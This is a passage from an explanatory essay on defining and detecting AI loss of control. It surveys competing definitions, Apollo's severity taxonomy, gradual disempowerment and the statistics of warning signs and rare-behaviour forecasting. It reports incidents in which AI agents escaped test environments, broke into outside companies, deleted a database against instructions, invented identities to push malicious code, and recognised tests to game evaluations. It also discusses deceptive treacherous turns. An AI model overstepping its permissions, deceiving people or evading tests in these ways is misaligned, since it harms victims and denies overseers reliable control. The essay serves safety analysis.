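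*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes how the idea then spread to companies and governments. Google DeepMind committed to assessing abilities that could help an AI system "undermine human control". California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers should identify and report, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats it as a systemic risk. Yet the *Playbook* found no clear, shared definition of loss of control that companies and regulators could act on, either in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries.

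### Losing influence without a rebellion

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) described how people could lose control without a hostile AI. They argued that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Shops sell coffee because customers have money, and customers have money mostly because employers need their work. In the United States, consumer spending had stayed at around 70% of GDP, and labour's share at around 60% for more than a century. Voting and boycotts matter as well, but Kulveit and colleagues thought people underrate the protection of being needed because they have never lived without it.

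If AI systems do most work better and more cheaply than people, that protection weakens. Companies that insist on close human supervision lose business to those that don't. People might stay rich for a long time while their influence over what the economy produces shrinks, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure basic necessities. Both could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so solving the technical problem that worried Bostrom would not be enough to prevent either outcome.

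One objection is that voters would notice and use the state to protect themselves. Kulveit and colleagues replied that this moves the problem to the state. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it no longer depends on its citizens' taxes while they depend on its payments, so it has less reason to listen to them. This explains the incentives well but doesn't show that the outcome is likely. A legislature can require human approval for important decisions, so that no domestic competitor gains by leaving it out. Competition between countries is harder to control, and Kulveit and colleagues concede that limits on AI would work poorly without international coordination. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios also assume uninterrupted technological progress.

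*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes unusually specific measures, including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, the proportion of popular content that people create, and the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether citizens can follow it. These figures are hard to interpret because all of them could also change in a society that was using AI well. Kulveit and colleagues list the thresholds beyond which human influence is in serious danger as an open research question.

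### Two rival views

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rejected the shared premise that AI is exceptional. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compared it to electricity, which changed almost everything, but slowly. They objected that utopian and dystopian accounts of AI both tend "to treat it akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). They argued that organisations take decades to rebuild themselves around a new technology, which leaves time to apply familiar methods such as monitoring, restricted permissions and fail-safes.

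Much of this is hard to dispute, since a system's abilities turn into power only when somebody gives it access, and people can refuse. The main disagreement is over whether familiar methods will still work on systems more capable than their supervisors. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, calls it deeply wrong to think that controlling AI requires no technical breakthroughs, and argues that gradual early effects don't make AI continuous with earlier technologies.

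People can check how fast AI is being adopted. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that AI models could hardly program four years earlier and now write most of the software at the leading AI developers. Electricity spread through factories far more slowly. This is little evidence of how fast hospitals or courts are adopting AI, but a loss of control would probably matter first at AI companies.

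Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, reached a stricter conclusion than most of the people worried about superintelligence, and did so from ordinary harms. All four worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They described five levels of agent, according to how much of a program's behaviour the model determines:

1. The model's output has no effect on what the program does next.
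2. The model chooses between paths that the developer wrote.
3. The model chooses which tool to use and with what inputs.
4. The model decides which steps to take and when to stop.
5. The model writes new code and runs it.

Mitchell and colleagues then examined how values such as privacy, security and accuracy are affected as a user gives up control. An agent with access to a bank account could drain it. An outsider could hijack an agent and make it send out confidential files, then use those files to find further victims. Steps that are safe one at a time could combine into something harmful. At the first four levels of autonomy, the developer determines what code can run and can block some of these harms in advance, but at the fifth, an agent can cause breaches that no developer foresaw. They found no clear benefit of full autonomy that would justify the risk, and recommended semi-autonomous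 systems that leave people some control.

They supported this with the example of a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The human check worked because those people had a separate source of information, which a supervisor who knows only what an agent reports does not have.

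The problem with the recommendation is that it could rule out everyday products, since any coding agent that writes a program and runs it comes close to the fifth level. Mitchell and colleagues did specify code that goes "beyond predefined constraints", so an agent confined to one folder may still be acceptable, though in practice that depends largely on whether the constraints hold.

### The framings side by side

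| Framing | What fails | How capable the system must be | Fast or slow | What people would see first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental convergence (Bostrom) | The system resists correction to protect its goal | Able to plan and to see people as an obstacle; superintelligent in the worst case | Fast, after a quiet period | Clumsy resistance, or nothing |
| Faulty design (Amodei and colleagues) | The objective, the checks on it, or the training | Any learning system; more autonomy makes it worse | As fast as a single accident | Unwanted side effects, and high scores for bad work |
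| Slow failure (*What failure looks like*) | Measurable targets replace what people wanted | Better than people at reaching measurable targets | Slow | Good figures and a vague sense that something is wrong |
| Sudden failure (*What failure looks like*) | Influence-seeking systems stop cooperating during a crisis | Understands the world in detail | Slow build-up, sudden end | Small failures, perhaps no medium-sized ones |
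| Power-seeking (Carlsmith) | People deploy systems that seek power and cannot correct them | Beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power; plans strategically | Either | Lying and unauthorised access by weaker agents |
| Autonomous replication (ARC Evals) | Nobody can shut down a system that pays for and copies itself | Able to earn money, copy itself and adapt | Either | Partial success on test tasks |
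| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | Institutions no longer need people | Better and cheaper than people at most work | Slow | More decisions and spending by AI systems |
| Normal technology (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Ordinary safeguards, through neglect or misuse | No particular level | Slow, over decades | Familiar accidents |
| Ceding control (Mitchell and colleagues) | Users give agents too much freedom to act | Already available in 2025 | Either | Privacy breaches, hijacked agents and compounding errors |

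These accounts can all be partly right, but they differ on who could notice the warning signs. An engineer reading an agent's logs could catch unauthorised access, but would learn nothing from them about labour's share of GDP.

### How the International AI Safety Report judges the risk

The governments at the Bletchley summit also commissioned a regular scientific review, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. The second edition is Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 countries nominated advisers.

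The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), described loss of control as "hypothetical future scenarios". Some experts found them implausible, some thought them likely, and others saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the outcome would be so severe. In the scenarios most often discussed, AI systems would need abilities well beyond those of the time and would have to use those abilities to undermine control, either because somebody designed them to or because of a technical fault. Researchers had seen only modest progress towards such abilities since May 2024.

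In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control, but said they were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. Models had also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations, so developers might miss a dangerous ability before release. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the experts were concerned about the ability to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist shutdown. Experts still disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was.

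Evaluations are weaker evidence of what models can't do if the models can recognise them, so the finding about tests partly undermines the experts' reassuring judgement. That judgement also covers only the systems that existed when the experts made it, before the strongest models of 2026 appeared.

### Agents already at work inside the laboratories

Between April and July 2026 the discussion moved from future systems to systems developers were already using. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports three disclosures from those months. On 7 April Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On 4 June it disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, warned that AI might soon be able to build its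 own successors without meaningful human oversight, and called for a globally coordinated way to pause. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies.

In 1965, Good described machines that design better machines. Carlsmith later treated the decision to deploy a dangerous system as the point at which it gains influence. But an agent that writes its successor's code has influence before anyone decides to deploy it, when customers and regulators may not know it exists.

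A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that the signatories wanted the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, which is a more modest request than a slowdown. OpenAI supported the letter in a statement, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that said AI might at some point speed up the development of new models so much that the world would need to pace it.

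Dario Amodei, the lead author of *Concrete Problems* and now Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September and proposed legislation in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) cites the 2016 paper and argues that the odds of disaster from building AI are not fixed. He writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. He would make risk assessments and outside testing compulsory, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. He would also require developers to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

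The waiting period addresses the problem Wiener raised in 1960, that people may not understand what a machine is doing until it has finished. It would help only if people used the time to check the model for problems and the model did not hide them. Amodei does not propose a general pause.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were received with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had already responded to the September essay by asking whether the industry should police itself at all. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to go public. The objection also applies to warning signs, because the employees best placed to notice trouble work for companies that could lose money by reporting it. Evaluators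 inside the laboratories would partly solve this problem, provided the companies could not choose them, dismiss them or decide what they publish.

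## What counts as losing control of an AI agent

Suppose a coding agent deletes a company's database against explicit instructions, and an engineer switches it off a minute later. This is a loss of control under a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, but not under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. People who look for early signs of loss of control need to know which definition they are using.

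### Five definitions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has the strictest definition, which requires that one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition's wording was "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues pointed out that this left it unclear whether cases where recovery is feasible but very costly would count. The 2026 wording includes those cases.

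The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which guides developers on the AI Act, has a much broader definition. It covers risks that arise when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the rest of the passage, which lists possible sources such as deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed. The definition doesn't require the loss to be permanent. It also sets no threshold for "reliably", which matters because a stop command that works 99% of the time has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 uses.

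*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, describes loss of control as situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), focuses on the operator and defines loss of control as a system departing so far from its authorised constraints that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the unwanted outcomes.

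The Senate bill, from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss-of-control scenarios are. As Stix and colleagues quote it, the bill counts a scenario as loss of control if an AI system "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", breaks its operators' rules, goes beyond its intended scope, or does any of several other things. The last item is unpredictable behaviour "so as to be harmful to humanity". Those words are more naturally read as limiting only the last item, not the whole list, so the definition would also cover a chatbot that answers in English when a user asks for French.

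### Where the definitions differ

The clearest disagreement is about recovery. Under the EU Code and the Senate bill, a loss of control counts even if people soon regain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term only for cases where regaining control would be ruinous or impossible.

They also differ on how capable the system must be. The bill sets no minimum. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says loss of control would take much greater capabilities than the systems it reviewed had. Stix and colleagues found that some researchers go further and use the term only for AI that is more intelligent than people. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that people can lose control to systems far below that level, and have been doing so for a long time. It fairly criticizes most writers on the subject for never saying what control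 is, and defines it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, having power over things is not enough, since a farmer with a great harvest who can't cook will still go hungry.

That definition is too broad to be much use as a warning sign, because a drought can also stop people from achieving their goals. But Chin and colleagues point out that control always belongs to somebody, which shorter definitions tend to miss. One group can be in control of a situation in which another has lost it.

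The definitions disagree about who loses control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say it is the operator. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) say it is the developer, who loses control when they can no longer reliably predict or steer the system. They add that people can't reliably control what they can't predict. This seems too strong, since Samuel could still switch off his checkers program even though it could beat him. Their distinction between control and alignment is more convincing. Alignment means that a system pursues the goals its developers intend, but a system with the wrong goals may still be under control if the safeguards around it are good enough.

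Definitions also differ on whether loss of control includes harm. RAND's definition includes bad consequences, while the EU Code's does not. Barrett and colleagues contrast the view that losing control of an AI is a harm in itself with the more common view that it is a hazardous state, which may or may not lead to harm. The common view is more useful for early warning, since people can sometimes notice a hazardous state before anyone gets hurt.

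### Active and passive loss of control

In active loss of control, an AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control, for example by hiding what it does or resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising meaningful oversight. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* gives two ways this can happen. People may delegate important decisions to systems whose decisions are too opaque, complex or fast to oversee, or they may trust the systems so much that they stop checking decisions they aren't required to check.

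Omohundro's chess robot would be an active case, and Wiener's bottle factory would be a passive one. A case can be active even if a person designed or instructed the system to undermine control, so the system need not have a will of its own, or even a goal it picked up by accident.

Researchers disagree on whether passive loss of control should count as loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets it aside in a footnote, and Uuk and colleagues leave it out of their assessment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* explicitly includes it, along with cases where people deliberately release highly agentic systems.

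Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a similar division as losing control *to* AI and losing control *of* AI, and illustrate it with the Soviet Union. Citizens gradually lost control to the system as they ceded property and free speech to the party. Meanwhile, the system developed behaviour that nobody fully controlled, and its leaders came to maintain it mainly for its own sake. The analogy is loose because a state is made of people with their own interests, but it shows both kinds of loss happening together. With AI, a passive loss could easily make an active one worse. For example, if people have not read an agent's logs for six months, they will not see it start to hide things.

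*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides cases by the response they require. In adversarial loss of control, a system intentionally works against people and adapts to their countermeasures, so people need a planned series of escalating responses. Accidental loss of control comes from how systems and institutions fit together, and includes over-dependence on AI as well as groups of agents that interact too fast for anyone to intervene. For accidental cases, the paper recommends circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading on a stock exchange, because breaking the connection stops the trouble. That is plausible for fast agents but less so for over-dependence, where a society may have forgotten how to manage without AI.

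### Apollo's three degrees of loss of control

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research tried to avoid the disagreement by looking at the disasters described in writing about loss of control. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four official or expert definitions. Twelve were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, and the rest include engineered pandemics, a war and failures of critical infrastructure.

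They placed each scenario by its severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and its persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and distinguished three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. Their examples are a coding system that wiped a live database despite instructions to change nothing, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which made a purchase when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.
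- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here. In one of them, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and people eventually take the systems offline.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would.

Stix and colleagues used economic impact as a proxy for severity and converted it to a score:

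score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A cost of $550 trillion scores 100 on the scale. The line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control is at $1.4 billion, which scores 62. They took this line from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted that figure for inflation. The least costly of the 12 scenarios cost about $30 billion, which scores 71. Since none fell below the line, they concluded that Deviation shouldn't count as loss of control.

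Stix and colleagues found it too hard to estimate the cost of persistence separately, so they used the same cost estimate for both axes. Every scenario therefore lies on the diagonal, and the graph can't show whether severe events are also hard to stop. They considered severity and persistence nearly equivalent for these 12 scenarios, which may be right, but the difficult cases are those where one is high and the other is low. An agent could destroy $5 billion worth of data in a minute and then obey the first command to stop. Another could be impossible to stop but have done almost no damage so far.

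Measuring harm in money has other problems. The same power cut costs less in a poor country than in a rich one, even if more people suffer. Slow disempowerment is left out because Stix and colleagues considered it too uncertain to include. The dividing line is also higher than it looks. The same US assessment put the threshold for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure at $100 million, but an AI-caused power cut that cost $1 billion would count only as a Deviation. People who write scenarios about AI disasters choose severe events, so the absence of less costly ones is weak evidence about what "loss of control" should mean.

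Apollo's summary of *The Loss of Control Playbook* calls the taxonomy "approximate rather than numerically sharp", but it is still useful because it has separate terms for a deleted database and human extinction.

### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

How far a failure can spread depends heavily on where people deploy the system and what they let it do. Stix and colleagues divide this into three factors.

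An AI system's deployment context is its use together with its setting. A system that transliterates old documents for an army is in a military setting, but a fault in it matters far less than one in a targeting system. Critical infrastructure, the military and AI research itself count as high-stakes settings, where a malfunction could do severe damage and may spread before anyone has time to respond.

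Affordances are the resources and channels through which a system can affect the world, such as an email account or an internet connection. Permissions are what people authorise it to do with them. An agent with access to a social media site may have permission to read posts but not to publish them. If it publishes one anyway, that is overreach, which means acting beyond its permissions, whatever the reason.

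Stix and colleagues advise granting only the affordances and permissions that the task requires. In the earlier example of the discount code, the developer follows this advice by offering the agent a copy of the database with no real customers in it. A restricted agent is less useful, though, so companies will continue to have reasons to loosen the limits. Stix and colleagues also expect that more advanced systems may be able to talk people into granting more access, or get round the limits themselves. They call the result a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has enough ability and access that a single malfunction could cause a disaster. Such a state could last for years without an incident, so the lack of one wouldn't show that people were safe.

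### Three questions and five hard cases

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it behaves in unwanted ways. That requires both a working means of stopping the system and somebody who knows when to use it. Stix and colleagues add that halting a system is different from interrupting a harmful process it has already started. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) likewise refers to control over an AI system "and its impacts". This gives three questions to ask about any case:

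1. Can someone stop it?
2. Would they know to, while it still mattered?
3. Would stopping it end the harm?

The table shows how five hard cases come out if one reads the definitions literally.

| Case | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | EU Code | RAND | IST | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a database and an engineer halts it | No | Arguably | Only if the result could be catastrophic | No | Yes |
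| A criminal's agent obeys its user | No | Depends whose control counts | Depends whose oversight counts | No, if the criminal is the operator | Yes, if it breaks its designers' rules |
| An obedient agent runs with nobody watching | No | No | Only if serious harm could follow | No | No |
| Copies of an agent run on computers no one can trace | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the result could be catastrophic | Yes | Yes |
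| The 2010 flash crash | No | No | No | No | Doubtful |

The definitions disagree most about the deleted database. The engineer knew to stop the agent and was able to, which prevented further damage but did not bring the data back. Stix and colleagues still count this as interrupting harm, which they compare to halting a row of dominoes partway without standing the fallen ones up again. They argue that the EU Code can't have been meant to cover such a case, because it classes loss of control as a systemic risk, with a significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale. This is a persuasive reading of the Code. The engineer still had control, though perhaps only because he happened to be at his desk.

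Whether "someone" can stop the criminal's agent depends on who that person is. The criminal can stop it at any time, but the victims can't. The developer may be able to cut off access to a model that runs on its own servers, but not to one the criminal has downloaded. This case is better called misuse, since the agent is under control and the problem is who controls it. It would become a loss of control if the criminal released an agent that he could not stop.

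The obedient agent is the most interesting case because even the Senate bill, which counts ignoring a trivial instruction as loss of control, does not cover an agent that does exactly as told for a year while nobody checks on it. Somebody could stop this agent but would not know when to. Barrett and colleagues, who borrow their method from the engineering of safety-critical systems, point out that an AI can work exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard. The IST paper discusses passive loss of control, but its definition requires the system to depart from its authorised constraints, which this agent has not done. Of the definitions above, only the Singapore Consensus plainly allows for such a case, and only if the system is advanced and people have no clear way of regaining control of it. One unwatched agent that somebody could switch off tomorrow would not meet that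 definition, but ten thousand of them might if nobody in the organisation remembered how the work used to be done.

Untraceable copies would count under nearly any definition, as long as nobody was directing them. People might know the copies existed and want to stop them, but have no way to do it. Apollo's cost-based graph handles this case worst, because copies that had done no damage yet would score close to zero on both axes, when they should score close to zero for severity and very high for persistence. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile system may leave dormant copies behind even after people contain it, so relaxing containment too early could let the threat return.

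In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss the same afternoon. Automated trading programs sped up the fall, but they were not AI agents in the modern sense, and none had to disobey anyone for the crash to happen. People could not have understood the crash in time to intervene, but an automatic five-second pause in a key futures market came just before prices there began to recover. Definitions limited to general-purpose AI reasonably exclude the crash. They would include the same event only if the traders were modern agents and the damage was hard to undo. The crash fits best under Gruetzemacher's accidental loss of control, where a cut-off has to work before anyone understands what is happening.

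### Too wide and too narrow

A definition as wide as the Senate bill's would make the serious cases hard to find. Suppose people report 10,000 incidents of disobedience in a year, and in ten of them somebody struggled to stop the agent. If all 10,000 count as loss of control, an investigator who picks reports at random will read about a thousand before finding one of those ten. Officials would soon ignore the term. Stix and colleagues worry that this kind of "crying wolf" could make people dismiss loss of control as a remote and speculative threat.

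A very narrow definition causes the opposite problem. If only irrecoverable cases count, the number of incidents stays at zero until it is too late to act. Uuk and colleagues note that people may be unable to detect the most severe incidents or trace them to their source, so even those might go uncounted. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and a definition that applies only after the emergency can't provide them.

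It makes sense to reserve "loss of control" for a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, stop or correct a system, and to record lesser failures separately as overreach or lapsed oversight. Stix and colleagues concede that some Deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine" for something worse. The cost of a Deviation is a poor guide to whether it is such a warning, because a $10 million mistake by an agent that stopped at the first command may be less worrying than a harmless mistake that nobody noticed for a month.

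## What makes an observation a warning sign

An agent that opens a folder its user told it to leave alone may be slipping out of control, or the user may have written a confusing instruction. Such an observation is a warning sign only if it is more likely when control is weakening than when it isn't. How seriously people should take it depends on how much more likely it is.

### Weighing a sign

Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio:

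likelihood ratio = P(sign, if control is weakening) / P(sign, if it is not)

At a ratio of 1, the observation shows nothing, however alarming it looks.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI systems tend to overreach, so a system picked at random has a 10% chance of being one of them. Sixty of the 100 show a certain sign, such as asking for passwords they don't need. If 20% of the other 900 also show it, there are 180 false alarms, and only 60 of the 240 systems with the sign, or 25%, tend to overreach. If only 2% of the others show it, there are 18 false alarms, and the figure rises to 60 out of 78, or about 77%. The difference comes entirely from how often the sign appears in systems that don't tend to overreach.

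The calculation is quicker in odds. A 10% probability is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by a ratio of 3 (60% over 20%) gives 3 to 9, and multiplying by 30 (60% over 2%) gives 30 to 9. A second, independent sign with a ratio of 3 would turn 3 to 9 into 9 to 9, an even chance. Two oversteps caused by the same badly written prompt aren't independent, so together they are not much stronger evidence than one.

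Incident reports usually describe what an agent did but not how often a harmless agent would have done the same. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis of that summer's incidents, lists what the test prompts said among its open questions. The answer would help separate the model's own behaviour from badly specified limits that people had set, and so help estimate how often a harmless agent would have acted the same way.

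### Preconditions, warning shots and failures

A precondition is something that a failure requires. An agent can't copy itself to an outside server without a network connection, so cutting the connection rules that failure out. Having a connection is only weak evidence of a problem, because most harmless agents have one too. If every system that is slipping out of control has internet access and so do 90% of the others, access is about 1.1 times as common among the systems that are slipping. Learning that a system has access would then raise the probability that it is slipping out of control from, say, 10% to 11%.

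The Institute for Security and Technology found three conditions common to the incidents it examined: testers had switched off some safety filters, nobody was monitoring in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. People should fix all three. But these conditions are facts about the tests, and they probably also held in many tests where nothing went wrong.

A warning shot is a real but limited failure which shows that a larger failure of the same kind is possible. Some writers define it by its effect on people instead. EA Forum's *Warning shot* reserves the term for a global catastrophe that reduces later risk by making people more concerned, and notes that a "warning sign" can be anything that raises concern, including a persuasive book. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* likewise describes events that could convince people who are waiting for more evidence. Persuasion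 matters for politics, but a book can alarm millions of readers without any agent behaving differently. It is better to keep evidence and alarm separate, because people's alarm may not match the strength of the evidence.

A warning shot proves that something can happen but is much weaker evidence of how often it will. It may also come too late to help with the failure itself. Gruetzemacher separates incidents where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible, and argues that the impossible kind requires investing now in limiting what an AI system could attack. Nobody can respond to such a failure after it happens, so a sign that appears only then is useless as a warning, however high its likelihood ratio.

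### What a clean record proves

Developers often report that a model did nothing wrong in testing. If it misbehaves with probability p in each run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. It is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

If a behavior never appears in 10,000 test runs, the upper bound on its rate is about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, 10 million uses of the model would produce about 3,000 cases. The true number may be zero, but the tests can't show that. Lowering the bound to one case in 10 million uses would take 30 million test runs in which the behavior never appears.

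This bound holds only if the runs are independent, reviewers notice every case, and the tests resemble real use. Ten thousand attempts at the same ten tasks provide far less evidence than attempts at 10,000 different tasks. If reviewers catch only half the cases, the bound doubles to 6,000 cases in 10 million uses. If a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, the calculation is invalid.

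Anthropic's review of its own tests gives an observed rate to compare with the bound. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which Claude had reached outside organisations' systems without authorisation, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a tester who did 10,000 runs would have had a 65% chance of seeing no such case. The estimate is rough because the six runs came from just three incidents. It is also an average over all the runs, and Claude could not have reached outside systems without a working internet connection. If only some runs had a connection, the rate among those was higher.

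The earliest of these cases dated from April, and Anthropic found it in July, in a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure. As far as anyone has reported, the model had not hidden anything. The case went unnoticed for three months because nobody had checked the record for this kind of behavior.

Outsiders have even less evidence. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research, who points out that companies are under more pressure to disclose incidents that harm others than incidents inside their own systems. If so, a year with few reported incidents is weak evidence that few happened inside the companies.

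### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

A count of zero also doesn't show how likely the behaviour is. A model that refuses a request in a test may be very unlikely ever to comply, or it may comply once in every thousand attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used that difference to predict behaviour too rare to appear in a small test.

They measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the behaviour in question. Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so they looked at how the highest values grow as the number of queries increases. They converted each probability p to a score:

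ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Among the riskiest queries, this score tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it.

For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries produces the behaviour once in 100 million attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 10,000. The number of zeros in the attempts figure has halved, from eight to four. The straight line means it halves again with every further tenfold increase in queries, so the riskiest of 10,000 queries should produce the behaviour once in 100 attempts, and the riskiest of 100,000 once in 10. A developer who tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly not have seen the behaviour.

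Jones and colleagues first tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Their method underestimated the risk, which is the dangerous kind of mistake, in 34% of its forecasts of the riskiest query, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. They also found that small chances add up, even when no single query looks worrying. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance of at least one case is 63%.

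Their other experiment is closer to loss of control. They generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, for assistants in areas such as sales and medicine. The model then answered multiple-choice questions in which one option would gain it power, keep it from going offline, or move its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or other important information elsewhere. On questions where no prompt in the small test had made the bad answer the more likely one, forecasts of that answer's highest probability were off by an average of 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, a modest improvement on the simpler model's 0.18. Forecasts of how many prompts would lead to a bad answer were typically wrong by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler model.

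The method relies on future queries being of the same kind as those in the test, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the kind of query changes. Their largest forecasts covered only 1,000 times as many queries as the test, whereas a popular model may answer billions. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is now long out of date, and choosing an answer about avoiding shutdown is very different from actually avoiding it. For agents, estimating each probability would take many runs, some of them hours long. Still, the approach suggests recording how close the system came to the behavior being tested for, even when the test doesn't find it.

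### A system that hides the signs

The obvious objection to looking for warning signs is that a sufficiently capable deceptive system would show none. Bostrom calls this scenario the treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so.

Suppose that 50 of the 100 overreaching systems in the earlier example can hide their overreach perfectly. Even with a test that catches the other 50 and passes all 900 harmless systems, a system with a clean record still has a 50 in 950 chance, about 5%, of being one that overreaches. Carlsmith also worries that penalties may only teach a system to avoid detection. If developers penalise the sign until only five of the 100 still show it, but the underlying tendency is unchanged, a clean result lowers the probability of overreach only from 10% to 9.7%.

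Even if some systems look clean because their harmful tendencies are hidden, a warning sign is still evidence of a problem in a system that shows it, provided that harmless systems rarely do. The objection therefore applies mainly to treating the absence of a sign as evidence of safety.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubted that many systems would get as far as hiding anything. In a 2016 passage quoted in LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn*, he argued that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to learn human values than to fake them, because a web of lies quickly becomes complicated. On this view, a badly designed system would give itself away early, in what people now call a "sordid stumble". But to pass a test, a system may only need to recognise it and do what the testers want for an hour. Goertzel's argument is stronger for a deception that has to last years, with many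 people watching from different angles.

The incidents of 2026 give some support to the idea of the stumble. The Institute for Security and Technology describes one agent that invented online identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, though the maintainer recognized the deception. In another case, Claude wrote in its reasoning that its next action would be a real attack if the internet were real, and was "not okay", then decided the setting was staged and went ahead. Some of the most capable systems of the year overstepped in ways that people could read about afterwards, so there has been a clumsy period of some kind, which Carlsmith had thought might never happen.

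It is unclear how long this will last. We know about these cases because someone caught them, so the list leaves out any deceptions that succeeded. The agents also seem to have been trying to finish a task, and deceiving a stranger to do that takes less planning than deceiving their own developers for months.

### Smoke that people can argue about

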